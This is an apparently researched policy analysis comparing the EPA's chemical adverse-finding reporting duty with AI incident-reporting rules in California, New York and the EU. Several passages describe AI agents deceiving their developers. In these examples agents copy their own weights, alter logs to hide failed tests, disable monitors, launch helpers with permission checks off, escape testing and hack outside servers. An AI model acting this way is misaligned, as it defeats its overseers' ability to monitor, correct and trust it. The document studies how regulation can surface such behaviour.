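Most of the project money paid for tests of whether nine of DuPont's products break down into PFOA. The tests proved harder than expected, and in 2013 DuPont spent the last $1.5 million on laboratory instruments for two universities. The rest of the project money paid for safer chemistry teaching in local schools.

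### The audit programme and the tap-water count

Count 2 looked strong on the facts because DuPont had found PFOA in people's homes at almost four times the company's own guideline. But the EPA had undermined the count with a programme meant to improve reporting.

In the 1980s the EPA had sued a few companies, including Monsanto and Union Carbide, over single unreported studies. Companies complained that the high penalties discouraged them from searching old files. The agency responded with the Compliance Audit Program, a one-time offer set out in the EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991). A company that searched its files and sent in what it should have reported would pay $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to $1 million in total. The EPA would seek no further penalty for those studies. A company official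 had to certify that the audit was complete. Two months later, the EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program Modification* (1991) let companies pay without admitting or denying a violation.

The offer brought in a great deal of information. Some 122 companies registered, and DuPont alone listed 1,380 studies: 24 on humans, 1,287 others, and 69 that it had already submitted late. The EPA charged $5,000 for each of those 69. At the EPA's rates for all three groups, DuPont would have owed $8,427,000, but the ceiling cut this to $1 million, or about $725 a study.

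The ceiling also gave companies a reason to send in everything they had. A company reached the limit after 167 animal studies and could then submit more at no extra charge, protected from later penalties for them. The EPA had said it did not want companies to "data dump", and Gunning later noted that the ceiling might have encouraged this. Yet the 1,380 studies DuPont submitted did not include the 1981 blood results. Count 1 survived because the agreement left the EPA free to prosecute a company for whatever it failed to submit. A similar amnesty might suit the first months of an AI law, since developers already hold years of test results, but the regulator would also need to be free to prosecute developers for findings they left out, and would need a way to sort the important findings from the rest.

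The programme went wrong over contamination data. The EPA suspended its contamination guidance on June 20, 1991, six days before DuPont began its internal review. In September the agency postponed the audit deadline for contamination data until six months after it published new guidance, which it expected to do the following spring. By 1996 it still had not published any, so it cancelled that part of the audit. In a revised agreement with each company, it promised not to seek penalties over contamination data that "predates" the new guidance.

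Because the replacement came only in 2003, DuPont argued that the promise covered all its water results from 1984 onwards. The EPA replied that the audit had dealt with findings made before mid-1991 and that the 1996 promise applied only to findings made after it, which left companies liable for what they had learned in the five years between. That is a strained reading of "predates", although the agency had said throughout that the statutory duty continued. Gunning refused to dismiss the count, but she wrote, "Quite frankly, I am having great difficulty making sense of the Revised Addendum", and observed that the EPA kept adjusting its interpretation.

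Nakayama conceded that the EPA might recover nothing on Count 2. For the settlement, the agency counted only the years from 1992 to 1996, at the lower daily rate, and arrived at $1,036,433. If a judge had counted only the last five years, the penalty on this count would have been zero.

An AI regulator could create the same opening each time it revises its guidance. It can easily avoid this by keeping the old guidance in force until the new version takes effect, and by stating in any amnesty the dates of the findings it covers.

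### Whether other companies reported more

Nakayama wrote that industry had sent the EPA significantly more section 8(e) notices since the first complaint in July 2004, along with more voluntary notices about findings below the reporting threshold. He gave no figures, and he was defending a settlement far below the theoretical maximum, so he had reason to stress its deterrent effect. The increase might also only reflect nervous companies reporting trivial findings.

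Still, by his account the increase began with the complaint, some seventeen months before the EPA announced any penalty. Companies seem to have reacted to the news that the agency would sue over a finding more than twenty years old, before they knew how much DuPont would pay.

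## What California and New York require developers to report

The two state laws for frontier developers apply mainly to events, unlike Section 8(e), which applies to information. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both require developers to report "critical safety incidents" to a state office, and the largest developers must also send that office confidential summaries of some of their risk assessments. The summaries are much closer to an adverse-finding duty than the incident reports are, but neither law specifies what a summary must contain.

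### California's four kinds of incident

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A company is a "large frontier developer", with extra duties, if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Every frontier developer, large or not, must report any critical safety incident, of which the Act defines four kinds.

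| Incident | What must have resulted |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) without authorisation | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm, apparently on a catastrophic scale |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | No harm, but the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

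A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing something on a short list:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
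- evading the control of its developer or user.

The second row seems to require that the harm itself reach that scale. A government would almost certainly learn of so many deaths without a report, but it might need one to learn that a model had contributed to them.

The reporting requirements have wide gaps below that scale. If an agent escaped its developer's control and destroyed $900 million worth of other companies' data without hurting anyone, the developer might not have to report it. If a foreign government copied the weights of a developer's best model, the developer would not have to report the theft until someone was injured as a result. Yet a thief with the weights can remove the refusal training and run the model without the developer's filters, so the theft defeats most of the safeguards as soon as it happens.

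Late amendments limited certain kinds of incident to those that result in harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature. The narrower definition fits badly with the Act's findings, in which legislators wrote that incident reports would help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge". The emergence of a capability is not one of the four kinds of incident. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, uses California's list but drops the injury conditions for stolen weights and loss of control.

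### Deception, and the exclusion for tests

Deception is the only kind of incident in the rules that requires no harm, so it is the closest to an adverse finding. For example, a developer might use a model internally as a coding agent, and the agent might copy its own weights to an outside server and edit the activity log to hide the copy. The agent would have deceived the developer to defeat monitoring while doing ordinary work. Evading the developer's control is on the Act's list of catastrophic behaviour, so the developer would find it hard to deny that the risk had materially increased.

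If the agent instead edits the log only to hide a failed software test, a safety researcher might find the deception just as worrying, because it shows that the model will tamper with its own monitoring. But the developer could plausibly argue that hiding a failed test does not *demonstrate* a greater chance of fifty deaths. SB 53's standard is more demanding than that of section 8(e), under which information only has to "reasonably support" a conclusion. The EPA also considers weak pieces of evidence together, as with the dizzy workers and the unsteady rats. SB 53 has no equivalent rule for small deceptions that each mean little alone.

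The Act excludes deception seen in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This exclusion makes sense because developers build tests that give a model an opportunity and a motive to deceive, and a well-built test will often elicit deception. If each of these results counted as an incident, the developers that tested hardest would file the most reports.

Such tests are a developer's best chance to see the behaviour before the model does any real work. Yet a model could disable its monitor in 40 out of 100 test runs without the developer having to report it, while a single similar act in real use could be reportable. A legislature could keep these results out of the incident rules and still require developers to report them as findings, with a threshold suited to test results.

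The exclusion covers only tests designed to bring out deception. A model that deceives its developer during an ordinary coding or hacking test can still cause a critical safety incident if the other conditions hold, but those conditions are hard to meet. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a hacking test in July 2026, a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) told a state hearing that the episode "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

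### Deadlines, contents and penalties in California

A developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of "discovering" it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The Act does not define discovery. The date of discovery will usually be clear for an injury but is harder to determine for deception. A developer might count from the day an engineer read the altered log, or from the day a committee decided that the log demonstrated increased catastrophic risk. The Act also has no equivalent of the EPA's rule that a company is treated as knowing what a prudent person in its position would know.

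The report can be very short. The developer must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model. The Act does not require the name of the model, the underlying evidence, or what the developer has done about the problem. Cal OES could presumably ask for more on its form, since the Act sets only a minimum. If the developer learns more later, it may amend the report but does not have to. By contrast, a chemical company that learns significant new information after reporting must send it to the EPA within 30 days.

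Only the state's attorney general can seek a penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a start-up with little revenue that has trained a frontier model must report incidents but faces no civil penalty under the Act if it fails to.

A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for the companies that can be fined. The Act does not make each day without a report a separate violation, so a developer that hid an incident for as long as DuPont withheld its blood results might still owe California only $1 million. Publicity from a lawsuit could matter more to a developer than the fine, as it seems to have for chemical companies in 2004, but the attorney general would first have to find out about the incident.

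### The confidential summaries

California also requires a large frontier developer to send Cal OES a summary of any assessment it makes of the catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, whether or not an incident has occurred. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and gives to Cal OES in writing.

This requirement covers part of what an adverse-finding duty would. The developer must report without being asked, even if nobody has been harmed and the model has not been released. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. The assessments should therefore include evidence of misalignment from a company's internal use of its models, such as Anthropic's discovery that Mythos 5.1 had occasionally launched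 helper agents with permission checks disabled.

The biologists' ratings from January mostly fall outside this requirement, which covers risks from internal use. The ratings suggest that members of the public could use the model to plan an attack after its release. The company might include them if it were worried that its own staff or contractors could do the same, but it would not have to.

They belong instead in a transparency report, which a large developer must publish when it deploys a new model. The report must summarise the developer's catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. It would be due when the model was released in March, and the company would not have to publish it if it shelved the model. Letting five outside biologists try the model in January would not count as deployment, because the Act exempts access given mainly for evaluation. Compliance with this rule is already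 in dispute. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that a watchdog called the Midas Project alleges OpenAI has not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control.

Timing is another weakness of the summaries. They are due every three months, so a developer can wait a full quarter to report something it discovers the day after sending one. The Act provides for written updates "as appropriate" but leaves the developer to judge when one is appropriate. The developer also decides when a worrying result counts as an "assessment", so there may be nothing to summarise while staff argue over the result and management orders more tests. The EPA rejected this kind of delay in reporting on chemicals, but SB 53 seems to allow it.

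The Act does not define "summary", and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page repeats the statutory sentence for developers without expanding it. A developer might, for example, have a 60-page internal assessment that mostly describes tests with ordinary results but includes two logs in which a model switched off a monitor, and a memo from two researchers who think the risk is moderate. Managers conclude that the risk is low. A one-page summary could report that conclusion, list the methods and mention "a small number of monitoring anomalies, since addressed". It might well comply with the Act even if it left out the logs, the researchers' disagreement and any tests that the company decided not to run.

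The main limit on such omissions is the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which also covers non-public statements. But late amendments exempted statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and managers who honestly believe the risk is low have a fair claim to that exemption. The redaction rules cover only documents that a developer must publish. The developer must describe and justify any cut as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. No similar rule applies to the confidential summaries, so the public may learn that something was removed from a published report while Cal OES receives a summary with no sign that anything is missing.

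Cal OES can do little with an alarming summary. The Act gives it no express power to demand the full assessment, and Cal OES must restrict access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The Act allows Cal OES to pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but does not give it the same permission for the summaries. Cal OES's annual report on incidents does not have to cover them either.

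### New York before and after March 2026

New York's legislature passed a broader law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, which lawmakers then passed as an amendment. She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the earlier text, so descriptions of RAISE written before then are often wrong about what developers must report.

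The June 2025 version used the term "safety incident". As Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains, this meant either a known case of critical harm or an incident of a listed kind that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". An earlier print of the bill from the New York State Senate sets critical harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and lists these kinds of incident:

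- a model autonomously doing something other than what a user requested;
- theft, malicious use, accidental release or escape of a model's weights;
- the critical failure of any technical or administrative control;
- unauthorised use of a model.

A developer could have had to report an incident even if nobody was hurt. It would have had to report stolen weights within 72 hours if the theft gave evidence of increased risk, as the theft of a leading model surely would. Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not run on its contractors' traffic for eleven months, which looks like a critical failure of a technical control. Anthropic could have replied that it found no clear misuse, but the test was whether the failure gave evidence of increased risk.

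The January panel would still have fallen outside the reporting requirement, because the model did what the biologists asked, with their employer's permission, and no control failed. Even the broader RAISE Act was an incident law, although "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" is close to the language that an adverse-finding duty would need. The Act's breadth was also a drawback, because AI agents constantly do small things that nobody requested, and developers would have had three days to decide which of them were evidence of a possible catastrophe.

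The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, adopts California's four kinds of incident and its thresholds for computing power and revenue. The earlier bill set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final law lowers these maximums to $1 million and $3 million and, like California's law, applies them only to large frontier developers. It also adds a penalty of $1,000 a day, but only for companies that fail to register with the state or to correct false information in their registration, not for those that fail to report an incident.

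### What starts New York's 72 hours

New York sets a shorter deadline than California and defines its starting point more carefully. The developer must report within 72 hours of determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or within 72 hours of "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. A court would probably hold the developer to whichever came first. If the "or" let the developer choose the later date, the second phrase would have almost no effect, because a reasonable belief nearly always comes before a determination.

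The reporting deadlines can fall weeks apart. Suppose an engineer reads the altered log at noon on March 3, 2027, and sees that the agent has copied its own weights and hidden the fact. A review committee formally classifies this as a critical safety incident on March 17. In New York, the report is due by noon on March 6. In California, it is due on March 18 if the developer discovered the incident when the engineer read the log, or on April 1 if it did so only when the committee ruled.

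"Reasonable belief" is the closest either state comes to the evidence standard in section 8(e), and a drafter could reuse it. But in New York, the developer must reasonably believe that an *incident* has happened. The lower standard therefore makes developers report sooner without adding to what they must report.

New York's confidential summaries work much like California's, with two improvements. A developer needs the receiving office's agreement to use a schedule other than quarterly, and that office may share the summaries with other parts of government. New York's law may also contain a drafting error. The clause exempting the assessments from freedom-of-information requests refers to section 1421, but the duty to send summaries is in section 1422. The equivalent reference in California's Act is correct, so New York's drafters may have copied the clause and then moved the duty. Someone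 requesting a summary could try to exploit the mismatch.

The New York office that receives the reports can also make rules, which is more important for an adverse-finding duty. It may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that serve safety and transparency, and might use this power to require reports of bad evaluation results without new legislation. Developers would argue, perhaps successfully, that the law's examples mostly concern information about incidents, and that an agency should not restore by regulation what lawmakers had just removed.

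California's office has much less discretion. It can make regulations that recognise equivalent federal reporting rules. The state's Department of Technology must review each year which models and developers the Act should cover, but that mandatory review does not include the definition of a critical safety incident.

### The position in December 2026

After eleven months of SB 53, no report of a critical safety incident appears to have become public. This is weak evidence that developers have filed none, because the reports are exempt from California's public-records law. Cal OES must report annually to the legislature and governor starting January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The first annual report will contain only anonymised and combined information, and the office will have little to combine if it has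 received two or fewer incident reports.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over its July hack, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) likewise describes a case about missing safeguards rather than a failure to report.

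State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes California should have kept his earlier, broader bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI opposed that bill and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. In August 2026 it asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that "could" get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The change would cover near misses and remove the need for an injury, but it would add nothing on biological weapons, and a bad test score would still not be reportable.

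Researchers disagree about how much this matters so early. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) calls SB 53 a critical first step meant to generate evidence for later laws, but concludes that California must ensure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The speed of change is a fair argument against prescribing how developers should build models, but a weaker one against requiring them to report what they find, since regulators most need those findings when the technology is changing fast.

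New York has not yet received a report under RAISE but has started to build an enforcement staff. DIGIT, the new Department of Financial Services unit that receives the reports, opened its registration portal on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law and said hiring was under way. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposed second version of the Act that would add independent audits by state-licensed auditors.

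The federal government could still override both laws. President Trump warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI, but the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found six months later that they were increasingly doing so. The administration does not appear to have sued over SB 53 or RAISE. The more direct threat is a draft bill in Congress, covered in GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. Those could easily include laws on what developers must report about their models. Congress has not passed the bill. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

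Each state can also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with incident-reporting standards at least equivalent to its own, and developers may then comply with the federal standard instead. New York would still receive a copy of every report, but California's Act does not require one, so Cal OES could stop receiving incident reports from developers that chose a federal standard it had designated.

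Until then, a developer covered by both laws has these duties:

| Duty | Trigger | Reporter | Clock | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California incident report | One of four kinds of critical safety incident | Every frontier developer | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Cal OES; an appropriate authority for the 24-hour report | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
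| California summary | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Cal OES | $1 million per violation |
| New York incident report (from January 1, 2027) | The same four kinds | Every frontier developer | 72 hours from a determination or from facts supporting a reasonable belief; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | DIGIT; an appropriate authority for the 24-hour report | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one, large developers only |
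| New York summary (from January 1, 2027) | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that DIGIT accepts | DIGIT | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

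## What the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice require developers to report

The European Union's AI Act also relies on incident reports. Its nearest equivalent to section 8(e) is in the Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily sign to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories submit a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report explains why a model's risks are acceptable, and signatories must update it if they later learn something that materially undermines that explanation. They may therefore have to report a bad test result even if nobody has been harmed. But the duty normally begins only when a developer places a model on the EU market, and it has no firm deadline for reporting new findings.

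### Two rules for serious incidents

Article 73 of the Act covers serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, a category that includes software for screening job applicants. Only the providers of these systems have to report under it, the law firm Latham & Watkins notes. According to the compliance guide *EU AI Act serious incident reporting*, they have 15 days from learning of an incident to report it to the national authority where it happened, and less time for deaths and the most severe incidents.

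The European Commission originally expected Article 73 to apply from August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that a later package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products to August 2, 2028. It is less clear whether the Omnibus also moved the date of Article 73 itself, but the article can have little effect until the other high-risk rules apply.

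The main provision for frontier developers is Article 55, which covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must report "relevant information about serious incidents" and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This duty has applied since August 2, 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone it.

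Both articles use the same definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) sets out. An incident or malfunction must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
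- serious harm to property or the environment.

In every case, the outcome must already have happened, so a danger that a developer discovers in a test would not count, and neither would the January panel of biologists. A breach of fundamental-rights law need not injure anyone, so an agent that published thousands of patients' records might cause a serious incident even if the patients suffered no further loss. The list doesn't mention theft of a model's weights, so a regulator would have to argue that a theft was, for example, serious harm to property.

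Developers have had little official help with these questions. The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on serious incidents, but it covers Article 73 and expressly excludes Article 55.

### What the Code adds to the incident rule

The Code's Safety and Security chapter fills some of these gaps. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text. Under Commitment 9, signatories must send an initial report by a deadline that depends on the type of incident.

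| What the model's involvement led to | Days to report after learning of that involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or self-copying of model weights | 5 |
| A death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 |

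The cybersecurity row goes further than the Act's own list. A signatory would have to report stolen weights within five days, whereas California's law requires a report only once someone has been injured or killed. Because the Act's definitions take precedence over the Code's, a signatory could argue that a theft with no further consequences is not a serious incident, though this would be hard to argue because the Code explicitly names such thefts.

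A signatory must report an incident even if it only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was responsible. Suppose an attack does lasting damage to a regional power grid on Monday, and on Wednesday an engineer at the developer finds evidence in a log that one of the developer's agents may have sent the commands. The report is due on Friday, even if the engineer is still checking the log. This standard applies only to the cause, and the damage itself must have occurred. New York's "reasonable belief" standard has a similar effect.

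The initial report must cover the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the developer's response and any advice for the authorities. The developer must update this report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The later reports add a root cause analysis, including any safeguards that failed, and describe any related patterns, such as data on near misses. These reports contain far more than California's "short and plain statement". However, they inform the AI Office of near misses only after a serious incident has followed.

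According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, the Commission published a template for these reports on November 4, 2025, with fields based on the Code's list. The Commission told developers that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025) records that the Commission wanted reports to be consistent. However, a standard form doesn't settle which incidents are serious enough to report.

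OpenAI's reports from 2026 show how much discretion this leaves developers. The company told the AI Office about its agents' hack of Hugging Face. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the hack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Independent security researchers said OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, in May, but OpenAI filed no formal report about it. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit a security flaw. It also did not report that agents had used a German-language website as an improvised message board.

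Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* revealed that OpenAI had not reported the RubyGems episode to the AI Office, which suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. That reading is defensible, because none of the four outcomes occurred if the agents did only what OpenAI describes. But a regulator would surely want to know that a developer's agents were accessing other people's systems, and in this case the public learned of it from outside researchers.

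### What goes into a Model Report

Under Commitment 7, a signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it places a model on the market, whether or not an incident has occurred. The report must justify in detail the developer's conclusion that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The Code names four such risks that every signatory must assess: loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks.

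Along with its argument, the report must include "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks" and explain how the developer ran and scored each test and, where applicable, how the scores compare with human scores. It must also compare the risks the model poses with safeguards in place to those it poses when testers have drawn out its full abilities. For each relevant evaluation, the developer must supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, along with any transcripts that materially affect the understanding of a risk. The AI Office can ask for more samples. The developer may redact the report only where national security law requires it.

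A developer that released its model in the EU in March would therefore have to include the impressions of the five biologists on the January panel. The Code's examples of evaluation methods include red-teaming and other adversarial testing, which weakens any objection that the panel was not a proper evaluation. Sending only the six unremarkable automated scores, as the developer might in a system card, would break its commitment. California has no comparable rule for its summaries.

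The panel's ratings might still arrive after the model's release. If the AI Office believes a signatory is acting in good faith, the signatory may send an interim report first and delay the full one by up to 15 business days. The interim report must contain the argument that the risks are acceptable but need not contain the test results, so the public could be using the model for up to three weeks before the AI Office receives those results.

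The EU's approach also partly addresses Arnold and Llerena's worry that a reporting duty discourages testing. Unlike section 8(e), Article 55 requires testing, and the Code specifies how to do it. Testers must try to draw out dangerous abilities at least as skilfully as the people likely to misuse the model. Signatories must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. A developer that skipped the biology tests to avoid a bad result would breach the Code and probably Article 55.

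### When a new finding requires an update

A signatory must update its Model Report when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its case for the model's safety "has been materially undermined". The Code's examples include a material change in what the model can do or tends to do, a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one, and anything else suggesting that the risk assessment was materially inaccurate.

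This duty is the closest European counterpart to section 8(e). Both depend on what a company has learned, and neither requires harm to have occurred. The Code's "reasonable grounds to believe" requires about as much evidence as section 8(e)'s information that "reasonably supports the conclusion". The Code fits AI better in one respect. Instead of depending on whether the risk is substantial, as section 8(e) does, it applies when new evidence contradicts what the developer has told the regulator, which is almost the definition of an adverse finding.

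But the developer writes the argument that its later findings have to undermine. If its Model Report argued that the model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons, and three biologists then rated its help highly, their ratings would plainly undermine that argument. If the report had argued instead that filters would stop anyone who asked for such help, the developer could say that the same ratings changed nothing. A vague argument is even harder to undermine, so a cautious lawyer might prefer one.

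The Code offers a partial remedy by requiring the Model Report to state the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's case would no longer hold. If any of those conditions occurs, that is a ground for updating the report. A developer might write, for example, that its case fails if two outside experts rate the model's help at 3 or higher on the 0-to-4 scale. Nothing requires the developer to be this specific. A statute could require it, and a regulator could then check later results against a threshold the developer chose before seeing them.

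The filter gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 is a harder case. The company changed its description of the February risk from "very low" to "low". A signatory in that position could argue that its justification for accepting the risk still holds, because a low risk is also acceptable. The AI Office could reply that an assessment which overlooked eleven months of unfiltered traffic was materially inaccurate. The AI Office's argument is probably stronger, but a duty to report any finding that contradicts an earlier statement to the regulator would make the dispute unnecessary.

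Timing is the Code's largest weakness as a reporting rule. The Code says that an update "should be completed within a reasonable amount of time", and the developer then has five business days from its own internal approval to send it. The update must also be based on a full new risk assessment. Suppose the model has been on sale since March 2027 and the developer receives the panel's ratings on June 1.

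| Step | Rule modelled on the EPA's | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Developer receives the ratings | June 1 | June 1 |
| New evaluations finish, after the 20 business days the Code suggests for most tests | Not needed before reporting | June 29 |
| Management approves the updated report, after an assumed week | Not needed before reporting | July 6 |
| Last day for the authority to receive it | July 1 | July 13 |

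A company that acted promptly would report less than two weeks later than under the chemical rule. But the Code sets no final deadline, so a company that disliked the results of its first round of new evaluations could order another round and argue that the delay was reasonable.

Developers must also send an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, which limits the delay somewhat. They can skip the update if the model's abilities and tendencies have not changed since the last report. Because this exemption depends on changes in the model rather than in what the developer knows about it, the six-month rule might not apply if a better test revealed an ability the model had always had. The AI Office would then have to rely on the developer to notice that its earlier case had failed.

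### Models that are not on the EU market

The January panel met two months before the planned release. During those two months the developer did not have to send the AI Office a Model Report, and it would never have had to if it had then shelved the model or kept it for internal use. Signatories promise not to continue developing or using a model unless they judge its risks acceptable, but they can add safeguards and continue without telling anyone what they found. They must send the AI Office their general framework for managing risk no later than about a week before release, but the framework describes methods and thresholds and need not contain the latest results.

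The gap comes from the Act's definitions. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, and a "provider" is a company that places a model on the market. A legal commentary in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) argues that this makes it unclear whether the duties to test, report and secure a model apply while it is still in internal testing.

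The months before the Hugging Face hack show how the gap can lead to harm. In late May 2026, an OpenAI team noticed that models in testing were escaping to the open internet (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). On June 27, a monitoring tool raised another alert, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. The agents then ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

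The May discovery was an adverse finding, so a rule like section 8(e), with its 30-day limit, would have required OpenAI to report it by the end of June. The AI Act's incident rule required a report only if the escape had already caused one of the listed outcomes, and it may not have covered the unreleased model that did most of the hacking.

The Code provides one indirect way to get such a finding reported. A near miss involving a "similar model", meaning one with materially similar abilities and tendencies, is a ground for updating the report on a model already on sale. If OpenAI was already selling in the EU a model similar to the one involved in the May escape, the escape could have obliged it to update that model's report. This would not work for the most advanced models, those far ahead of anything the developer sells, because the developer could say that no model on the market resembles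 them.

The view that the Act applies before a model's release has some support. According to the Code's first recital, developers should assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and Commitment 9 covers incidents along the "entire model lifecycle". The Commission evidently believes it can at least ask about the summer's incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the Commission's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. No court has settled the point. A new law could avoid the dispute by starting the duty during training.

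### Who is bound, and what the AI Office can do

The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains both reporting commitments. Meta refused to sign.

A developer that has not signed the Code must still obey Article 55 of the Act. Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects companies either to sign the Code or to comply in some other way. Article 55 requires a non-signatory to evaluate its models and report serious incidents without undue delay, but the Act sets no deadline in days. A non-signatory also has not promised to send the AI Office a Model Report or keep one up to date.

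*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The Act also sets no fine for breaking the Code itself. If a signatory withheld a finding that undermined its Model Report, the Commission could fine it only by showing that the signatory had also breached Article 55, perhaps by failing to assess and reduce the risk. Unlike the chemical duty, which is binding law, the EU's nearest counterpart is a voluntary commitment.

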